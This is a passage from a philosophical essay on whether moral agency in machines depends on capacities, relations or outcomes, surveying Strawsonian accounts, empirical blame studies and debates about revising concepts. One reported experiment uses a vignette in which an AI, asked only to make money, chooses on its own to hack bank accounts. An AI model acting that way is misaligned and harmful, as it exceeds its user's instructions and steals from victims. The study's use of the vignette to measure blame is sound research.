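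R. Jay Wallace argues in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) that it is fair to hold someone to moral demands only if she has powers of reflective self-control, which are the abilities to grasp moral reasons and to regulate her behaviour by them. It would be unfair to blame Ruth for breaking a rule she could not understand or could not follow. These powers closely resemble some of Himma's conditions for moral agency. But Wallace arrives at them by asking what blame does to people and what would make it fair, while Himma starts from a list he takes to be generally accepted.

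Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) gives relations a larger role. If someone is standing on your foot, you could point out that your pain is bad, which would give him a reason to move even if you had no authority over him. Or you could demand that he move, on your authority to make that demand. Darwall calls the reason given by such a demand second-personal, because it depends on one person's authority to make a claim on another. He thinks all moral obligation is second-personal, so that being obliged to do something includes being answerable to others for doing it. But the demand makes sense only if you assume that the man can recognise your authority and hold himself to what you ask.

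Darwall also limits what counts as a reason for blame. Miller (2014) reports in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* that Darwall credits Strawson with the point that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for holding people responsible. Laughing at your employer's joke may help your career, but that does not make the joke funny. Similarly, blaming Ruth might make her more careful even if she does not deserve blame.

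Miller argues that Strawson did not make this point, and McGeer (2014) reads him as openly consequentialist in part. Strawson's text leaves room for both readings. He says it is "far from wrong" to stress that blame regulates behaviour, but he also says that our practices express our attitudes and are not merely tools for controlling people. If Darwall is right about the reasons themselves, that counts against Behdadi's suggestion that the effects of blame can justify it.

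### The dilemma

Watson, Wallace and Darwall's answers all bring the agent's capacities back in. Patrick Todd presses this difficulty in *Strawson, Moral Responsibility, and the "Order of Explanation"* (2016). Beglin, in *Responsibility, Libertarians, and the "Facts as We Know Them"*, sets out Todd's argument as a choice between two readings of the reversal:

A. Whether someone is responsible depends on whether it is appropriate to hold her responsible.

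B. Whether someone is responsible depends on whether the community holds her responsible, or is disposed to.

Todd's opponents want to use the reversal against libertarians, who think responsibility requires a freedom that determinism would rule out. A libertarian can accept A and add that blame is appropriate only for people who have this freedom. B would exclude libertarianism, but it also implies that very young children would be responsible if their community held them responsible.

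The same argument applies to moral agency. Himma can accept A and say that it is appropriate to hold something responsible only if it can choose freely, deliberate and apply moral rules. The relational account then seems to become the traditional one. If its defenders choose B instead, a community can never be wrong about who is a moral agent. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had already objected that a society that did not hold women responsible would be making a mistake.

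#### If fittingness depends on capacities

A defender of A can reply that the traditional account leaves something unexplained, just as an account of creditworthiness would if it didn't mention lending. A borrower's creditworthiness depends on her income, debts and record of repayment, which are all facts about her. A bank can be wrong about those facts, and lending to her does not make her creditworthy. But the facts make her creditworthy only because people lend money and want it back.

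On this view, Himma may have listed the right capacities without explaining why they matter. Shoemaker makes a similar distinction about humour. Both sides can agree that a joke has properties that make it funny but disagree about why those properties count.

This disagreement affects what belongs on the list. According to Strawson, people who blame someone are concerned with the quality of her will. Beglin infers that it matters whether what happened came from her choice, what her reasons were, and whether she could appreciate the consequences of her action. It is much less clear why it should matter whether determinism is true. Beglin does not claim that this refutes libertarians, but they would have to show that our practice expresses a concern about their kind of freedom. Traditionalists who disagree about other capacities could settle their disputes in the same way.

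Still, anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal to the traditionalist. On reading A, two beings with the same relevant capacities are either both responsible agents or neither, just as two borrowers with the same finances are equally creditworthy. Himma and Semler share this principle. Human relations explain why the capacities matter, but nobody's attitude toward a particular being decides whether it qualifies as a responsible agent.

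#### If the community decides

Beglin's own proposal is meant to avoid B while keeping the idea that responsibility depends on human practice. He bases the standards on the concerns that lead people to hold one another responsible, not just on whom they hold responsible. For example, a restaurant kitchen whose staff want to get food out quickly may be badly organised by the staff's own standard. Similarly, people who care about the quality of one another's wills can all make the same mistake about somebody's will.

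If everyone in a village believed that babies cry out of spite and resented them for it, then under reading B the babies would be responsible for crying. On Beglin's account, the village would be mistaken, because resentment is a response to ill will and the babies have none. A villager could discover the mistake by learning more about babies, without relying on an outside moral standard.

The harder case is a village that knows babies mean nothing by crying but still blames them. Beglin answers that the concern with goodwill is too deep in human nature for this to be a recognisable human practice. He admits that this is partly an empirical claim, and points out that people everywhere seem to distinguish between someone who trips into them and someone who shoves them.

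De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, offer a reply that does not depend on human nature. They think our practices determine the criteria for being responsible, but whether anyone meets those criteria depends on facts about the world. In their example, the way people use the word "witch" determines that a witch would need evil magic powers, but it has never given anyone those powers. Similarly, if our criteria include certain mental capacities, blaming a being that lacks them does not make it responsible.

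De Mesel and Heyndels say that a community that knowingly and consistently blamed beings without those capacities would have different criteria and therefore a different concept, which they call "responsibility*". The babies in the second village would be responsible* but not responsible. De Mesel and Heyndels add that it would be appropriate to hold the babies responsible* only through objective attitudes such as disappointment or sadness, since resentment would not suit them.

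This reply preserves our verdict about the babies, but it is less convincing about the villagers. In the example, the villagers resent the babies and may even punish them. We want to say that this is unfair to the babies, not only that the villagers use a word differently. De Mesel and Heyndels can say that there is reason to worry about a world where people do this. But they do not think anyone can justify or criticise the whole framework of responsibility from outside it, so on their view our criticism of the villagers has to come from our own practice.

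That limit matters most to people whom a practice leaves out. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) reports Victoria McGeer's comparison that if convention decides who is responsible, being responsible is like being fashionable. A coat can't be fashionable if everybody who follows fashion thinks it isn't. Jules Holroyd objects that such conventionalism serves neurodivergent people badly, since Strawson places some of them outside the moral community. A person whom others wrongly regard as unable to answer for herself wants to say that they are mistaken, which she can't do if convention decides the matter. Beglin's account and the criterion view of De Mesel and Heyndels both let her say they are mistaken if she meets the criteria, but they help her less if the criteria themselves reflect the habits of the majority.

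### Building the capacities

McGeer connects capacities with relations in another way. In *Scaffolding Agency* (2019), she argues that people develop and keep the capacities needed for responsibility partly because others hold them responsible. When the customer reproaches Ruth, he treats her as someone who can respond to moral reasons. His reproach also makes her more sensitive to those reasons, both then and the next time she is tempted. McGeer thinks adults still depend on one another in this way, much as a building under repair depends on its scaffolding.

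Part of this is compatible with the traditional account. People need others to learn to speak, but once they can speak, the ability is their own. Likewise, Ruth might have learned from her parents to respond to moral reasons and now be able to do so alone. McGeer's stronger claim, that Ruth's capacity depends on how others continue to treat her, is harder to reconcile with that account. If she spent decades alone on an island, she might slowly lose the capacity. Two people with similar brains could then differ in moral agency because one of them lives among people who expect something of her.

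A traditionalist can reply that these two people would no longer have the same capacities, so the principle about equal capacities still holds. That is correct, but he would have to stop describing the capacities as features the agent has independently of other people. How much this weakens his position depends on how quickly moral sensitivity fades when no one's expectations sustain it, and philosophers cannot work that out from the concept alone.

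McGeer's view also gives people a reason to blame a child who cannot yet fully respond, though Darwall would ask whether the child deserves the blame or only benefits from it.

### How far the precedent goes

Strawson and his followers write mainly about responsibility. Semler distinguishes agents who can do wrong from agents who can also answer for it, so an account of responsibility is not necessarily an account of moral agency. Strawson says that when we exempt someone, we do not see him as under the kind of demands that moral obligations impose, or as "a member of the moral community". His exemptions therefore concern who has moral obligations as well as who deserves blame, which brings his account closer to moral agency. Darwall goes further by making answerability to others part of what a moral obligation is.

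Even so, none of them tried to say what kinds of things could be moral agents. Strawson writes throughout about people's attitudes toward other people, and asks whether determinism would make those attitudes unreasonable. His response-dependence was also not an accepted definition that later writers on machines could adopt. Shoemaker calls it the feature of Strawson's lecture that most people reject.

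The first step of the charge can be read in two ways. It may mean that nothing is a moral agent unless it has certain capacities. Watson, Wallace and Darwall would all agree, and so does Strawson when he says that young children are not yet "truly capable" of the full range of moral attitudes. Or it may mean that an agent's capacities fully define moral agency, so the definition need not mention relations to others. Strawsonians had disputed this second claim for decades before Coeckelbergh or Behdadi wrote about non-human agents, so a critic who calls it true "by definition" is taking one side in an existing dispute.

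Of the newer accounts, the precedent best supports the practice-based one, especially when that account defines moral agency as competence to take part in a responsibility practice. It gives the appearance-based account less support, because someone who resents an injury cares whether the other person really bore him ill will. If he learns that there was none, he has a reason to stop resenting it, however contemptuous the act looked. The precedent also counts against defining moral agency by outcomes, because a trodden hand may hurt equally in both of Strawson's cases, yet the injured person has much to resent in only one of them.

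De Mesel and Heyndels's view also limits how far a relational account can extend responsibility to machines. They allow that people may change their minds about who is responsible without changing their criteria, as when they learn that someone lacks a capacity they had assumed she had. By the same reasoning, people who discovered that a robot had the relevant capacities could start to blame it and still mean what they now mean by "responsible". If they knew that it lacked those capacities and blamed it as a matter of course, they would be using a new concept. A Strawsonian can therefore also object that blaming such a robot changes the subject.

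Daniel Tigard draws on this literature without redefining moral agency. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he argues that some ways of holding someone responsible could apply to machines even if others cannot. He relies on Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. Attributability concerns what an action shows about someone's character, answerability concerns the quality of her judgement, and accountability concerns her regard for other people. For example, we may call a colleague careless, ask her to justify a decision, or resent her for ignoring our interests, and we sometimes do one of these without the others.

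The division separates questions that are easily confused when, for example, a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian. Engineers might find that the robot regularly takes risks near crossings and call it reckless. They might also ask why it did not slow down and get an accurate explanation. But the pedestrian can fittingly resent the robot only if it showed disregard for her, which requires it to have some attitude toward her.

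The engineers treat the robot less like a person than it first appears. When we ask a colleague to justify a decision, we usually mean to reason with her, and she may persuade us that she was right. The engineers may want the robot's explanation only so they can repair it, which Strawson would call an objective attitude. To hold the robot answerable in the fuller sense, they would need to be able to give it a reason to slow down and have it slow down for that reason.

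## Do people judge moral agency by capacities, relations or outcomes?

Strawson's account of blame starts from reactions he expects his readers to recognise in themselves. Psychologists have since asked people how they react when a machine does harm. A critic who says that moral agency depends "by definition" on the agent's capacities is presumably describing the concept people ordinarily use, so these findings bear on the charge that defining moral agency by relations or outcomes changes the concept. Coeckelbergh also relies on the claim that, in ordinary practice, people go by how others appear to them.

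If the critic is right, people should judge a machine mainly by what they think it can know, intend or feel. If appearance matters in its own right, a machine with a human name and a friendly manner should get more blame than one without them, even when people believe both have the same abilities. If people think as Floridi and Sanders do, they should be more likely to see moral agency in machines that can do harm. Few people use the phrase "moral agent", so researchers usually ask about wrongness, blame, fault or responsibility instead.

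### Perceived minds

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared people's views of 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a chimpanzee, a corporation, a river and a plate. Each of the 975 participants, all living in the United States, saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 randomly chosen entities.

Participants answered questions about each entity on scales from 0 to 100. Two questions were about "agency", which here meant only planning and self-control, well short of moral agency. Two were about "experience", meaning the ability to feel pleasure and pain. To measure moral agency, the researchers asked how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

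The average moral agency rating was 94 for an adult human and 9 for a plate. The AI systems ranged from 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving. The Tesla scored about as high as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT scored about as high as a cat.

Perceived agency and perceived experience predicted ratings of moral agency about equally well. Among participants who gave an AI system the same rating for experience, those who rated it ten points higher for agency typically rated it 2.8 points higher for moral agency. When agency ratings were the same, ten extra points for experience went with a moral agency rating 2.6 points higher. But together the two ratings accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation, so participants were also responding to other things.

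When Ladak and colleagues analysed all 26 entities together, the link between experience and moral agency was stronger for AI systems than for the other entities, where it almost disappeared. This gives Véliz and Himma some support, since people seem to care whether a machine can feel before they hold it responsible. But the same participants rated corporations very high for moral agency and low for experience, so ordinary people do not seem to require feeling of every moral agent, unless the participants were thinking of the people who run the corporations. The comparison between AI systems and other entities was also exploratory, so it needs repeating.

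Joo (2024) also found, in an earlier study titled *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, that perceived experience mattered. She asked 180 people about incidents such as an AI that put people of high social status first in the queue for Covid-19 vaccines. Participants divided responsibility between the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived experience on a seven-point scale, they gave the AI about four percentage points more responsibility. An extra point of perceived agency added only one percentage point.

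Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found much weaker links when they asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. The fault that participants assigned to an AI system correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. However, participants rated the minds of AI systems they used every day, not the mind of the system in the case, which they may have imagined differently.

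None of these correlations shows which judgement comes first. A person who is angry with a machine may start to think it has a mind, rather than blaming it because it seems to have one. To find out, researchers have to vary the machine in the story.

### Knowledge, autonomy and harm

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 participants to judge a story about a potato farm, where Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season makes many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

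Knowledge made the largest difference. With the other factors set aside, it accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame, compared with 0.2 per cent for the outcome. For wrongness, the figures were 19 and 2 per cent. Participants attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company, and blamed all three much less when they acted in ignorance.

Participants who let the robot off because it did not know about the pollution seem to have excused it, in Strawson's terms, as they would an adult, rather than exempted it, as they would a baby. But the experiment did not test which capacities an agent needs to be open to blame at all. Every version of Jarvis could make decisions, and the story told participants whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

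The robot got somewhat less blame than the human and the company, especially when people fell ill. Strangely, when the robot had knowingly polluted the water, participants blamed it slightly less if people fell ill than if nobody suffered. This difference was only just statistically significant, so it may not be reliable. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible.

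Floridi and Sanders's outcome-based account defines a moral agent by the good or evil it can cause, not by what happens on one occasion, so these results don't refute it. Jarvis could poison people in every version, and whether he did depended on the weather. A better test would compare a robot that spreads a dangerous fertiliser with one that could not hurt anybody.

Ladak and colleagues' ratings come closer to such a comparison. Participants rated Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, higher than any other AI system on planning and self-control, and about the same as the Tesla on experience. Yet they rated it far below the Tesla on moral agency, and above only two other AI systems. The researchers suggest that participants were thinking of the harm each system could do, since a car can kill someone and a game-playing program probably can't. Replika and Wysa, two chatbots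 that offer emotional support, also scored high on moral agency, and bad advice from them could do serious psychological damage.

This is the best evidence that potential outcomes affect people's judgements, but there is another explanation. One of the questions was how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and participants may have pictured a fatal crash for a car but a bruised ankle for a Roomba. Participants also rated a river below every AI system, although a river can drown people. This suggests that the power to do harm is not enough on its own for people to see something as a moral agent. It does not count against Floridi and Sanders, who also require a moral agent to act autonomously and to adapt.

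Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how independently an AI acted while keeping the harm the same. In their story, an AI system steals money by hacking into bank accounts. When the user had told it to do this, participants rated the AI's blame at 47 out of 100 on average and the user's at 87. When the user had asked it only to make money and the AI chose the method, the averages were 74 for the AI and 50 for the user. These ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

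The stolen money cannot explain the difference, because it was the same every time. Nor can the AI's independence alone, since the user also changed from a criminal into someone who had made an innocent request. To learn more, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human. The average blame for each role was as follows:

| Role | When a human did it | When an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
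| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts to get it | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed humans 20 to 40 points more than the AI for the same conduct. The gap was largest for following orders, and Carro and Lagnado think this is because people assume that a human could have refused. If so, participants were judging by a capacity, the freedom to do otherwise, which fits the traditional account. But humans also look different from an AI and have a different place in society, so the comparison varied capacity, appearance and social position at once. The researchers also recruited the groups separately, which makes the comparison less reliable.

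### Appearance and relationships

Joo tried to vary how much of a mind people saw in an AI by describing it differently. In one version of the vaccine story, an unnamed program decided who should get the first doses. In another, the program was called Tay and described as a 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. Joo concludes from this experiment and a follow-up that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it.

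This seems to support Coeckelbergh, but the traditional account may also be able to explain it. A fondness for hiking does not make a program better at understanding who needs a vaccine, so participants seem to have blamed Tay for the way he came across. However, Joo added these details to make people think the AI had a mind. If the details worked, participants may have blamed Tay because they believed he could think and feel, which the traditional account can explain as a mistake about his capacities.

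In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine taking a moral dilemma to a chatbot. Participants who found the chatbot more humanlike or more alive were also more likely to think it could tell right from wrong, but only because they were more likely to think it acted independently and had intentions of its own. Once the researchers took those beliefs into account, the connection disappeared.

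We would expect that result if people used appearance as evidence of capacities. But participants also credited a more likeable chatbot with more moral ability without thinking it more independent, so its appeal may have affected their judgement directly. Because Liew and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, they could not show that beliefs about independence came before judgements of moral ability.

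People may also respond to a machine's body. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people who failed at a game held a robot more responsible the more they thought it could feel, but the researchers found no such link for a computer. A robot's body might make people take its apparent feelings more seriously, or treat the robot as a partner in the game.

The same uncertainty affects research on moral standing. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, discuss a 2024 experiment in which people showed more moral concern for AIs that had bodies, behaved helpfully, made their own decisions or expressed emotions. They take this as support for a relational approach, because participants relied on behaviour instead of verified consciousness. But making decisions and expressing emotions are also signs of a mind, so the result is also consistent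 with the view that moral standing depends on mental properties.

No published experiment seems to have varied potential harm, apparent mind and social relationship independently. Stuart and Kneer come closest, but they varied the actual outcome rather than the potential harm, and left out Jarvis's relationships. They describe an earlier experiment in which Bertram Malle and colleagues considered an agent's place in a social structure but not what the agent knew.

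A fuller experiment could use the delivery robot. In half the stories it would be heavy enough to injure someone, and in the other half it would be too light. It would either explain its decisions or show an error code. Residents would either have spent a year greeting it and complaining to it or never have met it. By testing every combination, researchers could see how much each factor affected people's judgments of moral agency.

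Researchers would still need to know whether people treat the robot's explanations as evidence of its capacities. To test this, they could tell some participants that the explanations were recordings and that the robot understood nothing. If those participants stopped blaming the robot, they had probably been judging its capacities. If they went on blaming it just as much, its appearance would seem to matter in its own right. But if Coeckelbergh counts such knowledge as part of how the robot appears, his account predicts the same result as the traditional one, and this kind of experiment couldn't distinguish between the two accounts.

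Most existing studies also use written stories and participants from the United States or Britain. Coeckelbergh's account is about how something appears to people who interact with it, and someone who reads two sentences about a robot has not interacted with it. People who have talked to a chatbot for months might judge it differently.

### What people mean when they blame a machine

How much people blame a machine depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Carro and Lagnado gave participants a separate scale for each party, so they could blame the AI without taking blame away from the user. In their first experiment, the AI got 78 out of 100. Joo's participants had to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility among the parties, and on average they gave the AI 8 per cent, compared with 40 for the programmers and 35 for the company. The two studies also used different stories, but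 someone can evidently give a machine a high blame score and still think that people should answer for most of what happened.

Nguyen and colleagues also had participants divide the fault between the victim, the AI, its user and the company that ran it. They first taught participants to look for a lack of care, a causal contribution and foreseeable harm. Participants gave the AI some of the fault in about a quarter of their judgements, and 36 per cent of participants did so in at least one case.

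These participants may have blamed the AI as a way of blaming the company. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If participants had meant the company when they blamed the AI, they should have moved the AI's whole share to the company. In 73 per cent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, they moved some of that share to the victim or the user.

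Much of this may come from dividing the AI's share proportionally among the other parties. One participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the figures became 12, 47 and 41, which are in almost the same proportions. But in 27 per cent of cases, the victim or the user was given more than a proportional split would produce. So at least some participants seem to have treated the AI as a separate party to the wrong.

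One participant thought that the AI had some freedom of its own even though a company had deployed it. Another gave it less of the fault for revealing a confidential manuscript because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". The second participant still put 20 per cent of the fault on the AI, so we can learn little about people's reasons from the percentages alone.

People can also blame a machine without thinking it deserves blame, as when a driver swears at a car that won't start. Stuart and Kneer therefore asked how much blame Jarvis deserved. They also checked whether participants meant it literally when they said the robot knew about the pollution. Participants could instead agree that it "knew" in quotation marks, or that it merely had information, but they did not prefer these weaker descriptions for the robot any more than for the human. This suggests that they did mean it literally,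 though they may only have been accepting the story's statement that "Jarvis knows this".

Even when people rate something's moral agency honestly and carefully, they are not defining moral agency. They may recognise moral agents by how they look and speak while thinking of moral agency as something else, just as parents recognise measles by the rash, though a child with painted spots does not have measles. A connection between ratings and perceived capacities also doesn't show that the ordinary concept consists of those capacities, because a Strawsonian would also expect people to ask what someone knew and intended before resenting them.

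Low scores on these scales are also hard to interpret. Participants gave a plate an average of 9 out of 100 for moral agency, although hardly anyone believes that a plate can do wrong. Some participants must have misunderstood the questions, answered carelessly or been thinking of the person who threw the plate. The Roomba's score of 23 is therefore weak evidence that people consider a vacuum cleaner even slightly capable of wrongdoing.

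## Do these accounts change the concept, or only the theory of it?

Philosophers who argue about machines sometimes answer different questions. One may be saying what moral agency is, another how to detect it, and another when people may treat something as having it. Their claims can then sound like rival definitions even if only one is a definition.

### What it is, how we tell, and when we may say so

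To be a competent driver is to have certain skills. Passing a driving test is evidence of those skills, although nerves or luck can make the result misleading. A valid licence justifies a car-hire clerk in handing over the keys, even if the customer turns out to drive terribly.

We can ask what moral agency consists in, what counts as evidence of it, and what justifies ascribing it. Evidence usually helps justify an ascription, but other reasons can matter more. A court has to treat a defendant as innocent until the prosecution proves its case, even if he is probably guilty, because convicting innocent people is so bad.

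Himma, Behdadi, and Floridi and Sanders all say what moral agency consists in. For Behdadi, it is the competence to take part in a responsibility practice. Coeckelbergh mainly says when people are justified in ascribing moral agency.

Johansson's account is harder to classify. She wants us to treat a robot as if it had the relevant mental states whenever it shows the usual signs of them. Behdadi and Munthe see several ways to understand this. She may think that mental states are more than their signs, but that only the signs matter in practice. She may think that mental states are nothing more than their signs. Or she may be making the same practical recommendation without taking a view on what mental states are, which Behdadi and Munthe consider the most charitable reading. None of these readings changes the definition of moral agency. Even the second changes only the theory of what a mind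 is, and moral agents must still have minds.

Behdadi and Munthe also suggest a better argument for Floridi and Sanders than the claim that mental states are irrelevant because nobody can observe them. If we can manage without a concept of moral agency that requires consciousness, we should do so for the sake of simplicity. But this is a reason to change the concept, and it assumes that the present concept requires consciousness. Johansson's approach weakens that reason, since it lets people keep the requirement and still decide cases by what they can observe.

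The objection that the newer accounts define something else therefore applies directly only to accounts of what moral agency consists in. Changes in how people apply a word can still change its meaning over time. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations for a living, and nobody had to propose a new definition for the word to come to mean a machine.

### Concept and conception

John Rawls made the distinction between concept and conception familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People who disagree about justice can share a concept of it, which is roughly that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons when they assign basic rights and duties. Their conceptions differ because they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary.

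The matching formula for moral agency is that a moral agent can act rightly or wrongly. Himma and Behdadi can both accept this while disagreeing about what acting rightly or wrongly requires. Floridi and Sanders can accept it too, if "acting wrongly" means only doing something that causes evil. The formula can't settle whether these accounts change the concept, because each side reads its own view into "act" and "wrongly".

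Asking what is true "by definition" doesn't help much either. Many nineteenth-century chemists would have said that atoms are by definition indivisible, and the word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". When physicists found that atoms have parts, they gave up the supposed definition and went on talking about the same things, rather than concluding that there were no atoms.

Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke explained how people with very different theories can be talking about the same thing. On their view, "water" refers to whatever the stuff in rivers and lakes really is, so people who knew no chemistry were talking about the same stuff as modern chemists. If "moral agent" works like this, it refers to beings with whatever feature makes ordinary adults able to do wrong. Even a very strange theory could then be a theory of moral agency, though probably a false one. Floridi can't easily use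 this defence, because he holds that nothing is an agent independently of a level of abstraction. On his view, agency has no hidden nature for a theory to discover.

### Replacing a concept on purpose

Floridi and Sanders's method is closer to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. Carnap set four requirements. In Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, they appear with Carnap's own example, in which the concept of temperature replaces the everyday concept of being warmer:

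- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. If one object feels warmer than another, its temperature is usually higher.
- **Exactness.** The new concept has more precise rules of use. Physicists can define temperature with reference to thermometers.
- **Fruitfulness.** It allows people to state many general truths. For example, if we heat an ideal gas in a sealed, rigid flask from 300 to 600 kelvin, its pressure doubles. Nobody could state that law in terms of what feels warmer.
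- **Simplicity.** Its rules, and the laws that mention it, are simple.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, his four criteria for explication are all matters of degree, and he allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old one. For example, biologists found it useful to stop classifying whales as fish, although the everyday concept of a fish had clearly included them. Carnap also thought that a concept has no single correct explication, and that several can coexist for different purposes.

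Floridi and Sanders's definition does well on exactness, since it specifies observables and lets people calculate whether a program has crossed a threshold. It is also fairly simple. It is weakest on similarity, because it counts dogs and email filters as moral agents. Its fruitfulness is hard to judge from the general statements Floridi offers. One is that any agent that causes good or evil is morally accountable for it, but this follows from his definition of "accountable".

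Pinder distinguishes full explication, which replaces the old concept in the relevant area of theory, from partial explication, which adds a new concept and leaves the old one in use. Even after a full explication, people can use the old concept outside that area, as a physicist does when she calls one dish warmer than another. Floridi and Sanders seem to want a partial explication. They say in the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that their approach "complements" the traditional one, and Floridi later denies that it makes the concept of responsibility redundant. Himma's "moral agent" is roughly what they would call a morally responsible agent. People who adopted their vocabulary could still say everything they said before by adding the word "responsible."

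### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson criticised Carnap's method in 1963, a year after his lecture on resentment was published. He wrote that to introduce exact scientific concepts is "to change the subject" rather than to solve the typical philosophical problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder thinks these famous lines have hidden a more careful argument, which runs roughly as follows:

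1. Science uses language for a narrow range of purposes, and everyday life uses it for many others.
2. Many philosophical problems arise from the concepts people use for those other purposes.
3. A concept designed for science doesn't serve the same purposes, so it doesn't give rise to the same problems.
4. So defining such a concept doesn't solve them.

Suppose a bowl of water feels warm to one person and cold to another, and they wonder whether it is really either. A thermometer reading of 25 degrees would not help them decide. Strawson thought that to solve such a problem, a philosopher has to either find the mistake in the reasoning behind it or show that its conclusion is acceptable, and then explain why things seemed otherwise.

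Strawson's examples of everyday uses of language include "appraising people's characters and actions", so moral agency is the sort of concept he had in mind. Imagine that the hospital's dosing program kills a patient, even though the doctors and engineers took every reasonable care. His family may be tempted by three claims that cannot all be true: somebody must have done wrong, no human being did, and a program can't do wrong. Floridi and Sanders could reject the last claim by saying that the program is a moral agent. But if they mean only that the program was the source of the harm, the family already knew that and wanted to know whether anyone had wronged the patient.

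Floridi's better answer is that people commit a "juridical fallacy" when they assume that all moral evaluation is about responsibility. A death can be terrible and have an identifiable source even though nobody is to blame for it. This lets him reject the family's first claim and explain why it was tempting, as Strawson requires. But he doesn't need the new definition to do this, because "The program killed him, and nobody did wrong" uses every word in its old sense.

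Carnap replied to Strawson that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and disappear when people use more precise terms. His work on scientific evidence contains an example. Suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 to 16 per cent. The result confirms that she has the disease if "confirm" means "make more probable", but not if it means "make probable enough to accept", say more than 50 per cent. Carl Hempel had shown that some innocent-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap thought this happened because some of the assumptions are about the first kind of confirmation and some are about the second.

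"Moral agent" may be ambiguous in a similar way, and people who disagree about whether a child is a moral agent may only be using different senses from Semler's list. But pointing out the ambiguity helps only people who have confused two senses. The patient's family had not confused the source of the overdose with someone who had wronged him, so distinguishing the two more sharply would not by itself answer their question.

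### Can a definition change and the subject stay the same?

Recent philosophers have extended Strawson's objection to any deliberate change of concept. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) quote Herman Cappelen's version, which he calls "Strawson's Challenge". According to this challenge, people who change what an old word applies to end up answering new questions instead of the old ones.

Cappelen replies that a topic is less fine-grained than the meaning of a word. As Huetter Almerigi (2024) describes his view in *Do you value topic continuity*, people are talking about the same topic when both they and we say that they are. If a woman and her grandson argue about whether two men can marry, they may apply "marriage" to different couples, but both would say they were arguing about marriage. By this standard, most of the debate about artificial moral agents has stayed on one topic, since its participants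 quote and contradict one another. However, some of them also accuse others of changing the subject. Cappelen's standard gives little help there, because these participants no longer agree that they share a topic.

Sally Haslanger gives more weight to what a concept is for. In one of her examples, schools address letters to "parents" to reach whoever is bringing up the child. On a strict definition, a grandmother raising a pupil is not his parent. Counting her as one changes the definition but serves the school's purpose better. Prinzing (2018) also argues, in *The Revisionist's Rubric*, that the objection fails if the original concept survives the proposed change, and he too judges survival by function.

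Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye identify a concept by its origin, so it can acquire a new meaning and still be the same concept. The newer accounts all took the term "moral agent" from earlier moral philosophy, so they would probably pass this test. But the patient's family still wouldn't know whether their question had been answered, because a concept could keep its origin and end up being about something else.

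What people are trying to find out also matters. Belleri (2021) argues that only "semantically progressive" inquiries permit a change of meaning. An engineer who asks which programs a hospital should monitor can define "moral agent" however she likes, as long as she identifies the right programs. People at an inquest who ask whether anybody wronged the patient can't redefine the term so freely. Floridi and Sanders sometimes do work like the engineer's, but they also present their account as showing what kinds of thing can be moral agents. A reader who asked that question in the old sense can reasonably object if the sense has changed.

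### Vargas on responsibility

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas deliberately revises a closely related concept, moral responsibility, in a proposal that is not about machines. He separates a diagnosis of how people now think about moral responsibility from a prescription for how they ought to think about it. He argues that ordinary thinking includes a belief in libertarian freedom. Someone who thinks this way assumes that Ruth, the shopkeeper who kept her customer's money, could have returned it even if everything up to that moment, including the state of her brain, had been exactly the same.

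Vargas sees no good reason to think that people have this kind of freedom. He recommends that we give up the assumption but keep holding one another responsible, because the practice helps people recognise moral considerations and act on them. Little would change in the shop. The customer would still resent what Ruth did and ask her to explain it. He would still accept "I misread the note" as an excuse, and he still wouldn't reproach a baby for grabbing a coin. But he would no longer infer that Ruth had libertarian freedom from the fact that she was responsible.

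A libertarian can object that this conclusion was the important one, since without such freedom nobody really deserves blame. The precedent is therefore open to dispute, but it does show that a philosopher who openly revises what people believe about responsibility can still have a good claim to be discussing responsibility, because he leaves so much else in place.

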